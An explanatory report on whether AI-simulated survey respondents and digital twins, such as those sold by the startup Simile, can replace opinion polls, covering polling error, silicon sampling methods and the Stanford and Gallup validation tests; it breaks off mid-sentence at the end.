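# Can AI-generated respondents replace opinion polls? Simile's claim and the evidence

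## What Simile claimed and what Morris objected to

An AI respondent, sometimes called a synthetic respondent, is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to answer survey questions as a person would. Questioning many of them is sometimes called silicon sampling. In the simplest version, the prompt contains a persona, a short description of a person (52, Republican, lives in Ohio), and the model answers as that person. A digital twin takes more work to make because it requires data about one real individual, often collected through a long interview. The model then answers as that individual.

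Simile, a California startup with roots at Stanford University, sells digital twins that it calls "agentic twins". Its founders say the twins predict what real people will say and do, and are accurate enough for companies to consult before making decisions. G. Elliott Morris, a pollster who writes the newsletter Strength In Numbers, says AI cannot replace polling because AI respondents give inaccurate answers and using them betrays the public.

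Morris was not replying to Simile. He published his article on 2 September 2025, six months before the Wall Street Journal ran Belle Lin's profile of Simile, "Can AI Replace Humans for Market Research?", in March 2026. He was also writing about opinion polls, while Simile's clients mostly ask about products and customers.

### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a small part of it, often about 1,000 people. The method depends on how those people get into the sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, sends letters to addresses picked at random from a list of all US home addresses, according to its *Q&A* on threats to polling with Courtney Kennedy, its head of survey methods. Gallup (2025) recruits a standing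 panel of about 100,000 people by dialing random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, then draws samples for particular surveys from that panel.

Asking some people instead of everyone brings in chance error, which pollsters call sampling error. For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the usual 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000 people and about 10 points for a sample of 100. The result for the whole population, called the topline, is therefore much more precise than the result for a subgroup such as young adults, who may number only 100 in a sample of 1,000.

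Samples also over-represent some groups, because some kinds of people answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose young adults make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the sample. Each young adult's answer then counts double, and everyone else's counts slightly less than once. If 70 percent of the young and 40 percent of the rest support a policy, the raw sample shows 43 percent support and the weighted one 46 percent. The correction works only for traits the pollster knows about and weights on, and only if the young people who answered resemble those who did not. Kennedy notes that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because pollsters had weighted them badly.

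### Why buyers want an alternative

Most people a pollster contacts never take part. If one in a hundred does, 1,000 interviews require 100,000 attempts, all of which cost money in letters, calls and reminders. Kennedy says Pew's surveys cost more than most both for this reason and because Pew lets people answer by web or telephone, since some groups of Americans are reluctant to fill in surveys online.

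Pollsters can avoid the problem cheaply by using an opt-in panel, made up of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for rewards. Opt-in and probability polls may give similar results when they measure all adults' opinions on a simple matter, such as approval of the president. Opt-in polls do worse on young adults and on rare behaviors and beliefs, such as military service or support for political violence. This is partly because of bogus respondents, who click through a survey as fast as they can to collect the reward and tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. If 2 percent of the public holds some belief and another 5 percent of the sample says yes to everything, the poll will show more than three times the real figure. News organizations have had to retract stories based on opt-in polls.

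AI makes the fraud easier to scale. In Pew Research Center's illustration, someone running five bot accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey would make about $30,000 a month. A Pew panelist has only one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so they could make about $22 a month using a bot.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents, which ran in the two weeks after the November 2024 election. The methods were trap questions, a commercial prescreening system, and matching names against a national file of registered voters. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method did so reliably, and the voter-file match increased error because it also removed genuine respondents.

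So a company considering AI respondents is often comparing them with a flawed survey of real people, and a fair test requires specifying which kind of survey. Matching a good probability poll is much harder than matching a cheap online panel.

AI respondents also offer things that no human survey does. The Ash Center at Harvard University says pollsters can use them to generate more data on groups too small to measure well, and can ask follow-up questions immediately to learn the reasoning behind an answer. A thousand simulated members of a small group cost almost nothing, but they add no information about the group beyond what the model and its data already contained. The formula above would give them a margin of error of 3 points, but that margin would not measure how accurately the model represents the group.

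Corporate buyers seem to be attracted mainly by the number of questions they can ask. Sri Narasimhan, who runs customer insights at the drugstore chain CVS, told the Journal that he no longer has to stop at a certain number because the simulated people do not tire. Joon Sung Park, Simile's chief executive, made the same point in an August 2026 interview on Latent Space's podcast episode *Simulation*. He said that surveys take money and time, but that the main problem is that people "are just not available", and that nobody would answer 1,000 questions for one vendor.

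### What Simile sells and what it claims

Park founded Simile with his two doctoral advisers at Stanford, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, and with Lainie Yallen, who had worked on the commercial side of other startups. The three researchers drew wide attention in 2023 with Smallville, a simulated town in which 25 AI characters kept memories, made plans and organized a Valentine's Day party. Companies then began asking whether they could run their market studies in a simulation, Park recalled in June 2026 on another podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*. Before starting the company, the team built AI agents modeled on about 1,000 real Americans and reported that the agents matched those people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

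The venture capital firm Index Ventures announced in *Life, the Universe, and Simile*, a post of 12 February 2026, that it was leading a $100 million round in Simile. On 30 July, Simile raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led that round, as reported by Dina (2026) in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Revenue grew fivefold in the five months between the rounds, according to *The Human Layer of AI*, a post by Bain Capital Ventures, another investor.

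A client starts by naming a population, such as Californians in their 20s and 30s. Simile recruits such people through survey vendors, with consent and payment, and gathers interviews, survey answers and records of behavior such as purchases. It also runs controlled experiments, in which people face the same choice with one detail changed. It builds the twins from these data, and the client can then put new questions to the whole group or any part of it without going back to the real respondents. Twins built from a poor panel could reproduce its faults. Lin reported yearly fees from $150,000 to several million dollars.

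Simile's public claims are far broader than its product. In the company's launch announcement, *The Simulation Company*, the founders describe "the first AI simulation of society" and a model under development that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". The uses they name are rehearsing earnings calls, modeling the outcomes of lawsuits and testing policy changes. Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) quotes the company's mission as simulating all eight billion people on earth "accurately and honestly".

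Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 percent. Dina points out that these figures are the company's own, and they mean little without a definition of a match. Park gave Sequoia Capital's interviewer a more exact standard. For survey-type questions, Simile compares the spread of simulated answers with the spread of real ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two across all answer options. If real people split 50, 30 and 20 percent over three options and simulated respondents split 40, 35 and 25, the gaps are 10, 5 and 5 points and the distance is 0.10. Park regards anything below about 0.15 as strong evidence for making a decision.

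On a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference in the share that answers yes. The twins could report 41 percent support where the true figure is 55 and still pass. An error that large may be acceptable for dropping the weakest of ten product ideas, but it is several times the sampling error of an ordinary poll, and on a contested policy it would turn a majority into a minority. The threshold is a maximum, and Simile's typical error may be much smaller, but the threshold shows what kind of decision the company has in mind. Simile said in its July funding post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*, that the new money would help it develop a "confidence model" to predict how accurate each simulation is. A buyer with no human survey to check against would need such a prediction.

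Published accounts disagree about the size of CVS's simulated panel. The Journal reported that in the spring of 2026 CVS was about to expand its roster to 100,000 simulated people. Dina wrote in July that CVS had already used 400,000 twins the previous autumn. Bain Capital Ventures credits the CVS program with 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 human participants. Both figures match SocSci210, a research dataset of 210 social science experiments that, according to the newsletter Turing Post, holds 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. The 400,000 may well be people whose answers were used to train a model, rather than twins that CVS can question.

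### How market research became polling

Lin's headline was a question about market research, and the examples were also about market research. CVS had consulted its simulated customers about medicine for pets, among other things, and learned that people do not find giving it a chore. Later coverage extended the idea to opinion polls. Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by ‘the Sims’ Wants to Revolutionize Public Opinion Research* opened with the poor reputation of public opinion polls and presented Simile's idea as replacing "all that" with AI.

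Park has been more careful about politics than this suggests. In June he told Sequoia Capital's interviewer that simulating elections was not something Simile was necessarily going into at the time. In August he told Latent Space's hosts that the company had "not worked deeply with politics" yet and wanted guardrails in place before serving that market, though he had no doubt that demand existed. He was less clear about whether agents would replace human panels. Where clients have historically used human panels, he said, "we can now replace with agents", but he then added that "this is not replacing human panel". He seems to have meant that the twins answer the questions while real people still supply the data. That is a fair description of the product, but little reassurance to firms that sell panelists' answers.

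Gizmodo's reading had some basis. Simile advertises tests of policy changes, and Bain Capital Ventures lists voters and politics among the areas the technology could reach. Simile's best-known partner is Gallup, one of the oldest polling companies. On its homepage, Simile describes their joint product as a "transparent, replicable, and empirically validated" simulation platform anchored in Gallup's nationally representative panel.

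Gallup's own account is more cautious. Its researchers Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, write that Gallup is still validating the method with agents based on about 1,000 of its panel members. They rule out simulated responses for Gallup's published population estimates and its tracking research, and promise never to present them as human answers. The possible uses they describe are testing a questionnaire, refining a hypothesis and exploring the views of hard-to-reach groups, all before or alongside a real survey. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) nevertheless lists Gallup among the customers with whom the product is "in production, at scale".

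The claim that AI will replace opinion polls is thus mostly other people's summary of Simile. The company itself makes the narrower but still large claim that its twins can stand in for many of the surveys businesses would otherwise commission.

### What Morris objected to

Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, put two charges into his subtitle. The use of models such as ChatGPT to mimic human respondents "betrays the public", and it "provides inaccurate answers to key questions". He opened with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a supercomputer interviews the single most representative American, predicts everyone else's vote from that one conversation and fills every elected office in the country, so that nobody has to cast a ballot. Polling, Morris wrote, was edging toward this dystopia. Over the previous year several startups had begun to use language models as a stand-in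 for human interviewees in products that they called "AI polls", and he named one of them, Aaru, a New York company. (Park is an Asimov reader too. To explain what simulation is for, he likes to cite the *Foundation* novels, where scientists who can calculate the future of a galactic empire use the result to shorten a dark age.)

Morris criticized general-purpose models told to play a respondent, and Simile markets its product as something different. Park is nearly as critical of the general models as Morris is. He told Latent Space's hosts that leading models reach perhaps 50 to 60 percent on the general population and as little as 20 or 30 percent on the narrow groups clients care about, and that nobody should base a decision on them. He did not say how he had measured this, and as a founder he has an incentive to rate the free alternative low. Both men expect a chatbot with a persona to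 be a poor substitute for a survey, but they disagree about whether interviews and behavioral data fix the problem. An experiment that shows ChatGPT failing as a respondent therefore supports Morris's criticism of the products he described, but it is evidence against Simile only if the company's twins fail in the same way.

Simile and Morris both have a commercial stake in the dispute. Simile sells twins, and much of the praise for its results comes from firms that own part of it. Morris works with Verasight, which sells surveys of people and would lose business if clients decided they no longer needed such surveys. Gallup has business interests on both sides.

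Their dispute raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the AI answers are accurate, which researchers can test by asking AI respondents and people the same questions. The second is which uses they are accurate enough for, since an error that is harmless when choosing between two store layouts can lead to a wrong prediction in a close election. The third is whether it is legitimate to replace people's answers with AI answers, even accurate ones. Kennedy expects that AI may get better at imitating respondents, but she holds that the point of polling is to ask real people, an objection that no level of accuracy would answer.

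## How AI respondents are made, and where their errors come from

The usual method for creating AI respondents comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which coined the term "silicon sampling". The study used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Models have changed a great deal since then, but most academic tests still follow roughly the same steps.

### From a persona to a percentage

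The builder first decides whom to represent. A language model learns from text, much of it from the internet, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Argyle and colleagues therefore took their cast from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and made one simulated person for each real respondent. In symbols, with $V$ for a vote and $B$ for a person's background,

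$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

The human survey provides $P(B)$, the mix of backgrounds in the population, so the model only has to estimate $P(V\mid B)$, the chance that someone with a given background votes a given way.

The next step is to write the persona. Theirs was a few sentences in the first person, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and a few other traits. Small additions to a persona can change the results a lot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52.

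The builder then sends the model either one question per request or the whole questionnaire at once. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) compared the two methods by simulating 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Sending the whole questionnaire at once was at least as faithful as sending one question per request, and cost about $302 for 60,360 completed questionnaires, or about $5 per 1,000. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to Tewari's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*.

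Finally, the builder records the answers, weights them if the personas do not already match the population, and adds them up. This stage also involves judgment. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), for example, gave its models no "don't know" option and dropped such answers from the human data too. That makes the comparison fair, but a poll that left out undecided people would lack information its readers want. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined four other choices: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling the answer scale. Because of such choices, two competent teams could simulate the same survey and publish different results.

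### One answer or a spread of answers

A persona with six traits describes thousands of real people who disagree. If 70 percent of them support a policy, a model that imitates them well should answer "support" in about 70 of 100 requests. In principle it can, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word.

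Chatbots tend to give the same answer each time they are asked the same question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put opinion questions from Pew surveys to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. They also asked the model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78 percent of requests.

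They trace much of this to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions. In all three model families where they could compare the two versions, the tuned model's answers were further from the requested distribution than the raw model's. Raising the temperature does little to fix this. For some questions, one answer was so dominant that recovering a 70–30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

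Suppose 70 percent of the population belongs to a group in which 60 percent support a policy, and 40 percent of everyone else supports it. True support is 54 percent, but a model that always gives each group's majority answer will report 70 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the errors would cancel and the model would correctly report 50 percent overall, but it would show a gap of 100 points between the groups instead of 20. A correct overall result is therefore weak evidence that the subgroup results are accurate.

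Builders have several ways around the problem. They can read the model's probabilities directly instead of drawing an answer at random, as Argyle and colleagues did when they had GPT-3 complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...". Other researchers have found, though, that these probabilities can be too spread out as well as too concentrated. Builders can also let the model answer in free text and use a second program to match the text to a point on the answer scale. Or they can shuffle the answer options and reword the question from one request to the next. Jang and colleagues used this last method to cut the average total variation distance from Pew's human results from 0.46 to 0.36, which is still poor by the standard of Simile's chief executive, who looks for a distance below about 0.15.

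### Twins, and polls with no respondents at all

A digital twin draws on one person's own interview, so the twins of two 52-year-old Republicans from Ohio can give different answers. Repetition is also less of a fault in a twin, since real people often give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Argyle and colleagues said that their personas do not simulate specific individuals, but a twin is supposed to. Researchers can therefore check it against the person it copies, as the Stanford team behind Simile did in its interview study.

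Building twins from interviews brings back the old problems of sampling, since people who accept a long interview about their lives may differ from those who refuse. Twins also go out of date, because an interview from the spring can't include the person's reaction to a scandal in the autumn.

The third design asks the model for the overall result directly, without simulating respondents. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had the model estimate what share of each of 20 demographic groups would choose each option on 84 policy questions. These estimates were usually closer to a large human survey than the totals from simulated individuals were. Jang and colleagues found the same when they asked about the whole public in a single request. The distance from Pew's results fell to 0.22, less than half that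 of the persona method. Models seem able to describe a range of opinion that they fail to reproduce when they simulate respondents one at a time.

Asking the model directly is inexpensive and makes clear that the output is a model's estimate. But it gives the client no simulated individuals to question further, and those are much of what Simile sells.

### The case for the method

Argyle and colleagues argued that AI respondents can work because people's opinions correlate with their identities, and the text a model learns from records those correlations. They argued that GPT-3 contained many slants, one for each kind of person whose words it had learned from, rather than the single slant people had usually assumed. In their account, a persona selects among these slants. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the model's patterns match real ones.

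Their voting test gave some support. Among people who voted for one of the two main candidates, GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's share in 2012 at 39.1 percent, against 40.4 percent among the ANES respondents it was imitating. For Donald Trump in 2016, the figures were 43.2 and 47.7 percent. For the 2020 election, held after GPT-3's training data ended, it put Trump's share at 47.2 percent against 41.2, which was 6 points too high.

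The other argument is that pollsters already do something similar. Morris himself wrote in Strength In Numbers (2026) that "all polls are models now". By one estimate he cites, even the most rigorous probability surveys get answers from only 1.6 to 3.4 percent of the people they approach, so their results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. When he reweighted his own polls using different but defensible assumptions about party membership, the Democrats' lead in the race for Congress moved from 7.1 points to 9.2.

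Recht (2026), in *Polls Without People*, follows this path to its end. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, describes a standard technique in which the pollster predicts everyone's answer from their demographics and then uses a real sample to correct the prediction:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for the population} + \text{average of (answer} - \text{prediction) in the sample}$$

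If the model predicts 56 percent support, but support among the people sampled is 6 points lower than the model predicted for them, the estimate is 50 percent. Recht observes that a pollster who fully trusts the model can drop this correction. Doing so leaves only the AI respondents. Morris's critics can therefore fairly say that he draws his line along a continuum, but dropping the correction is a large step, because no other part of the formula checks the model's predictions against people's answers.

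### The case against

The obvious difficulty is events that the training text does not cover. GPT-3's correlation with individual votes held up in 2020, but a presidential election is an easy new event to predict, because most people vote for the same party as last time. A new war or an unfamiliar ballot measure has no comparable past vote to predict from. A builder can add recent news to the prompt, and the model will then infer a reaction from how similar people reacted to similar things before. It will miss cases where people react differently this time, and finding those cases is often the reason for commissioning a poll.

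The method is also least accurate for people whose identity is a poor guide to their opinions. In the 2020 test, GPT-3's predicted vote matched the reported one for 97 percent of strong partisans and 82 percent of weak ones. For independents who leaned toward neither party, the match rate was 53 percent, close to chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that such people are hard for anyone to predict because they are conflicted about both parties and less interested in politics. A pollster can ask them directly instead of predicting their votes.

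Newer models' answers still vary less than people's do. In the Singapore study, GPT-5.4 came moderately close to people's average answers on immigration and morality but understated how much people differ. Lam and colleagues also mapped which opinions tended to occur together in the same person. The simulated population's map looked little like the human one, a mismatch that comparing averages question by question would not have revealed.

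AI respondents also depend on past polls. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their model's training data ran to October 2023, while the survey they tested it on came out in March of that year, so that data may have included summaries of the results the model was predicting. A high score on an old survey can therefore reflect memorized results. Builders also rely on human surveys at nearly every other stage, for the mix of personas, the weights and the benchmark for checking the output. If AI respondents replaced polls, builders would lose the data they need to keep the respondents current.

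### Why more agents do not help

All of these faults are biases, meaning errors that push the result in one direction and, unlike sampling error, stay the same size however many agents answer. The total, the root-mean-square error, combines bias and sampling error:

$$\text{total error}=\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the public splits evenly on a question, a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is its total error if the sample has no bias. An AI system with a constant bias of 6 points, the size of GPT-3's miss in 2020, would have a total error of at least 6 points.

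| Source of the estimate | Bias | Chance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 people | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 AI agents | 6 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 AI agents | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Random sample of 69 people | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Adding 99,000 agents improves the estimate by 0.2 points, and the result is still only as accurate as a random sample of about 69 people. Morris's partner Verasight also found in its own tests that more agents did not help. The extra agents do make the estimate look more precise. The usual formula would give the large system's estimate of 56 percent a margin of error of 0.3 points, when the true figure is 50 percent.

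Large surveys of people can fail in the same way. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents a survey run through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week and still overstated how many American adults had received a Covid vaccine. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calculates that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses was typically no more accurate on vaccination than a random sample of two people would have been.

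The bias varies from question to question rather than staying at 6 points, and nobody knows its size for a question that no human has answered. A client therefore can't measure it once and subtract it, or assume it will cancel out when comparing people's preferences between two products. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method uses similar questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers the model can contribute before the margin of error becomes too narrow to contain the truth as often as it should. That number sets the margin for the new question and gives a rough idea of how many human respondents the model can replace. However, the margin is guaranteed to be reliable only on average over similar questions, and the method again requires existing human surveys.

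Real polls are biased too, so the first row of the table understates their error. A poll of 1,000 people with a 2-point bias has a total error of about 2.5 points, the same as a perfect random sample of about 385. Polls in primaries for senator and governor miss the gap between the top two candidates by 13 points on average, according to Strength In Numbers. The imaginary AI system's 6-point error in one candidate's share would be a 12-point error in the gap in a two-candidate race, so it would be about as accurate as a typical primary poll. It would be far less accurate than the probability polls of the 2024 presidential election, which missed the gap by 3.3 points on average.

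### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

These comparisons assume that people agree on the right answer. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts this and asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts a quantity that will exist later, such as a count of ballots. A measurement has to capture something that exists now, such as the share of voters who favor a candidate today, which Recht considers much less definite.

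If a poll is a forecast, it should be judged only by how close it comes to the outcome, whatever its method. Some experts predict elections without talking to voters, using the president's approval rating and economic growth. By that standard, AI respondents are one more forecasting model. Recht, otherwise a skeptic, calls language models excellent at prediction.

To count as a measurement, a poll's result must depend on what people think and change when they change their minds, not just be accurate. Tewari, a machine learning researcher, compares a poll to a thermometer. Nobody would trust a thermometer that asked an AI model to estimate your temperature. The estimate would often be correct, since most people are near 37 degrees, but it would be wrong if you had a fever and nothing in your description indicated it.

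GPT-3's 2020 result shows how much the two standards can differ. It missed the ANES respondents by 6 points, so it was a bad measurement of them. But it would have been a very accurate forecast of the election, because it put Trump's share of the two-party vote at 47.2 percent and his actual share was about 47.7 percent. That accuracy was almost certainly luck. The respondents leaned toward Joe Biden more than the country did, and GPT-3's error about them happened to offset that skew.

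When human and simulated samples disagree, Recht asks why anyone should believe the online panel. In *Off to the Races* (2026), he also questions why anybody needs to measure how people would vote in an imaginary election held today. That is a reasonable complaint about horse-race polls, and the election eventually shows who was right. Most policy questions have no such result to check against. If a simulation estimates what share of Americans wanted a stricter gun law on a given day, the only way to check it is to ask people. A company that predicts sales of a new shampoo, by contrast, can later compare its prediction with actual sales.

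## Tests of AI copies of interviewed people

Simile's best-known number comes from the Stanford interview study, which compared digital twins' answers with those of the people they copied. Other researchers have since tested twins and found worse results, partly because they asked about less familiar subjects and compared the twins with stronger alternatives.

### The Stanford study

The 85 percent figure comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They first released the study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and revised it heavily in late 2026. Simile's founders Park, Liang and Bernstein wrote it with eight other researchers, one of whom holds equity in the company. The team designed the study and collected the data before Simile existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

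A survey firm recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. They were not a probability sample, and Democrats (35 percent, against a target of 27) and people with more schooling were overrepresented. In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, a program that read questions aloud, transcribed the replies and chose follow-up questions. To avoid tailoring the interviews to their own tests, the researchers used a script from an existing sociological study, the American Voices Project. It starts with the person's life story and later covers subjects such as arrests in the family. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of tests.

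Those tests were of four kinds. Participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They filled in a 44-item personality inventory that scores people on five traits. For real money, they played five economic games, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. They also took part in reruns of five published experiments, each comparing people who see different versions of the same material. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

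The researchers then made several twins of each person. One was based only on demographic facts, such as age, gender, race and political leaning, and another on a short paragraph the person had written about themselves. The others were based on the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. The 2024 version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the revised one uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

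### Where the 85 percent comes from

In the 2024 version, interview twins picked the same GSS answer as their human originals 68.85 percent of the time. The people themselves repeated their first answer 81.25 percent of the time when they took the survey again. Dividing the twins' score by the people's gives what the researchers call normalized accuracy:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25}=0.847\approx 85\%$$

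They divide by self-consistency because it seems unfair to penalize a twin for missing an answer that the person would not repeat. But a twin's accuracy can exceed the person's self-consistency. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time, two of that person's answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always says "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time, which gives it a normalized accuracy of 118 percent (80 ÷ 68).

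The bottom of the scale is a bigger problem than the top, because a guesser who knows nothing about the individuals can already get most of the way to a score of 85 percent. The right-hand column below shows how close such a guesser gets, calculated by dividing each match rate in the revised version by 79.5 percent, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| Basis for the answer | Exact matches on the GSS (%) | Normalized accuracy (%) |
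|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 | 44 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Twin with a self-written paragraph | 59.7 | 75 |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
| Twin with interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 percent, so only scores above that are informative. The interview twins closed half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, the twins with interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds, and the demographic twins closed about a twentieth. This is a bad result for the ordinary persona method, even with a strong model. It supports Simile's basic idea, because knowing a lot about a person did help the model predict that person's answers.

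The knowledge may not have to come from an interview. Answers to other survey questions helped just as much, although the model was then predicting part of a survey from the rest of the same survey, which is easy. Park and colleagues also tested shorter interviews by deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript. The twins' match rate fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, which preserved about three-quarters of the gain over demographics.

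Some of the gain comes from answers that participants already gave in their interviews. The researchers estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The revised version leaves out 27 GSS questions that were too similar to something the interviewer had asked. Their removal may be one reason why the interview twins' normalized accuracy rose only from 85 to 87 percent when a much stronger model replaced GPT-4o. But the small increase also suggests that better models alone will not close the gap quickly.

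The figure describes a research prototype, not the product Simile sells. Stanford holds the data, participants consented only to academic use, and Park and colleagues state that nobody has used the interviews or the twins commercially. Simile's own twins copy different people, draw on additional data such as purchases, and answer different questions, so they could perform better or worse than the prototype.

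### Personality, money and experiments

The interviews' value varied across the other three tests. They helped with personality, where the correlation between twins' and people's trait scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.83 with the interview. People's own scores correlated at 0.95 across two attempts.

Interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in economic games, where money was at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, interview twins were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins tended to act too much like the calculating players in economics textbooks, and giving them more information about the person did not correct this. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews capture how people describe their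 values better than how they act under particular incentives. They suggest adding records of observed behavior, which Simile says it does, but their study did not test whether that helps.

In the experiments, the researchers checked whether twins would react to a change in the material as people did. Among twins with both interviews and survey answers, the five effects came in almost the same order as the human effects (a correlation of 0.92) but were typically about five times as large. With demographics alone, they were about eight times as large. In one experiment, the human participants and the interview twins showed practically no effect, while the demographic twins showed a clear one. Five experiments are too few to establish much, but they suggest that twins like these might show a client which of several messages has the strongest effect while badly overstating what any of them would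 achieve.

### Matching people and matching a population

All the GSS scores above measure how well each twin's answers match its person's. A pollster needs an accurate topline, which a high match score doesn't guarantee.

Take a yes-or-no question. Let $a$ be the share of people who said "no" but whose twins say "yes", and $b$ the share who said "yes" but whose twins say "no". Then

$$\text{match rate}=1-a-b \qquad\qquad \text{error in the topline}=a-b$$

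The match rate depends on how many mistakes the twins make in total, while the topline depends on whether the mistakes cancel. Suppose ten people answer a question, six with "yes" and four with "no":

| What the twins do | Match rate | Reported "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Make four mistakes, two in each direction | 60% | 60% |
| Make two mistakes, both turning "yes" into "no" | 80% | 40% |
| All give the most common answer | 60% | 100% |
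| Give the right set of answers, but shuffled among the people | 52% on average | 60% |

The twins with the best match rate wrongly show the majority view as a minority view, while the shuffled twins reproduce the overall result exactly even though their answers don't predict any individual's. With a match rate of 69 percent, the error in the overall result on an evenly divided yes-or-no question could be anything from zero, if the mistakes in each direction cancel out, to 31 points, if they all go the same way.

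The shuffled twins would fail on questions about subgroups, because Republicans, Democrats, renters and cat owners would all come out at about 60 percent. Individual accuracy therefore matters to a company that wants to question any subgroup of its customers, as Simile's clients can. But few studies have tested it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used AI respondents. Thirty-five had compared only the average answers with people's, 11 had also checked how the answers were spread, and just six had compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

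In their revision, Park and colleagues also measured how far the twins' average answer to each GSS question lay from the people's average. The typical gap was 0.31 standard deviations for demographic twins and 0.16 for twins with both interviews and survey answers. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these gaps would correspond to errors of about 15 and 8 points. The 8-point error is well within the limit that Simile's chief executive considers good enough for a business decision, but more than twice the margin of error of a 1,000-person poll.

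The richer twins also came closer to the human range of opinion, with 87 percent of the human spread, compared with 70 percent for the demographic twins. But both kinds of twins held attitudes that matched their ideology too closely, so a poll of them would show a country more polarized than the real one. The average correlation between an attitude and a person's place on the liberal–conservative scale was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 among the richer twins, and 0.57 among the demographic twins.

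### Gallup's validation

Gallup is better placed than the Stanford team to test whether Simile's method can describe the public, because it can draw on a probability sample. Starting in the fall of 2025, about 1,000 members of its panel sat for in-depth interviews. The agents are built from those interviews and answers to ordinary survey questions, much like the most accurate agents in the Stanford study. Gallup then compares the agents' answers with those of panel members for each person, for whole surveys and for the population.

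In a May 2026 article, Marlar and Ritter called the early results for the general population "close enough" to human answers to justify continuing, particularly on questions close to the interview topics. They gave no figures, so "close enough" could mean a gap of 2 points or 10, but they promised to publish the validation results later. The standard was also modest, since the results only had to justify more research.

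Gallup and Simile are now building agents on other topics and plan to find out:

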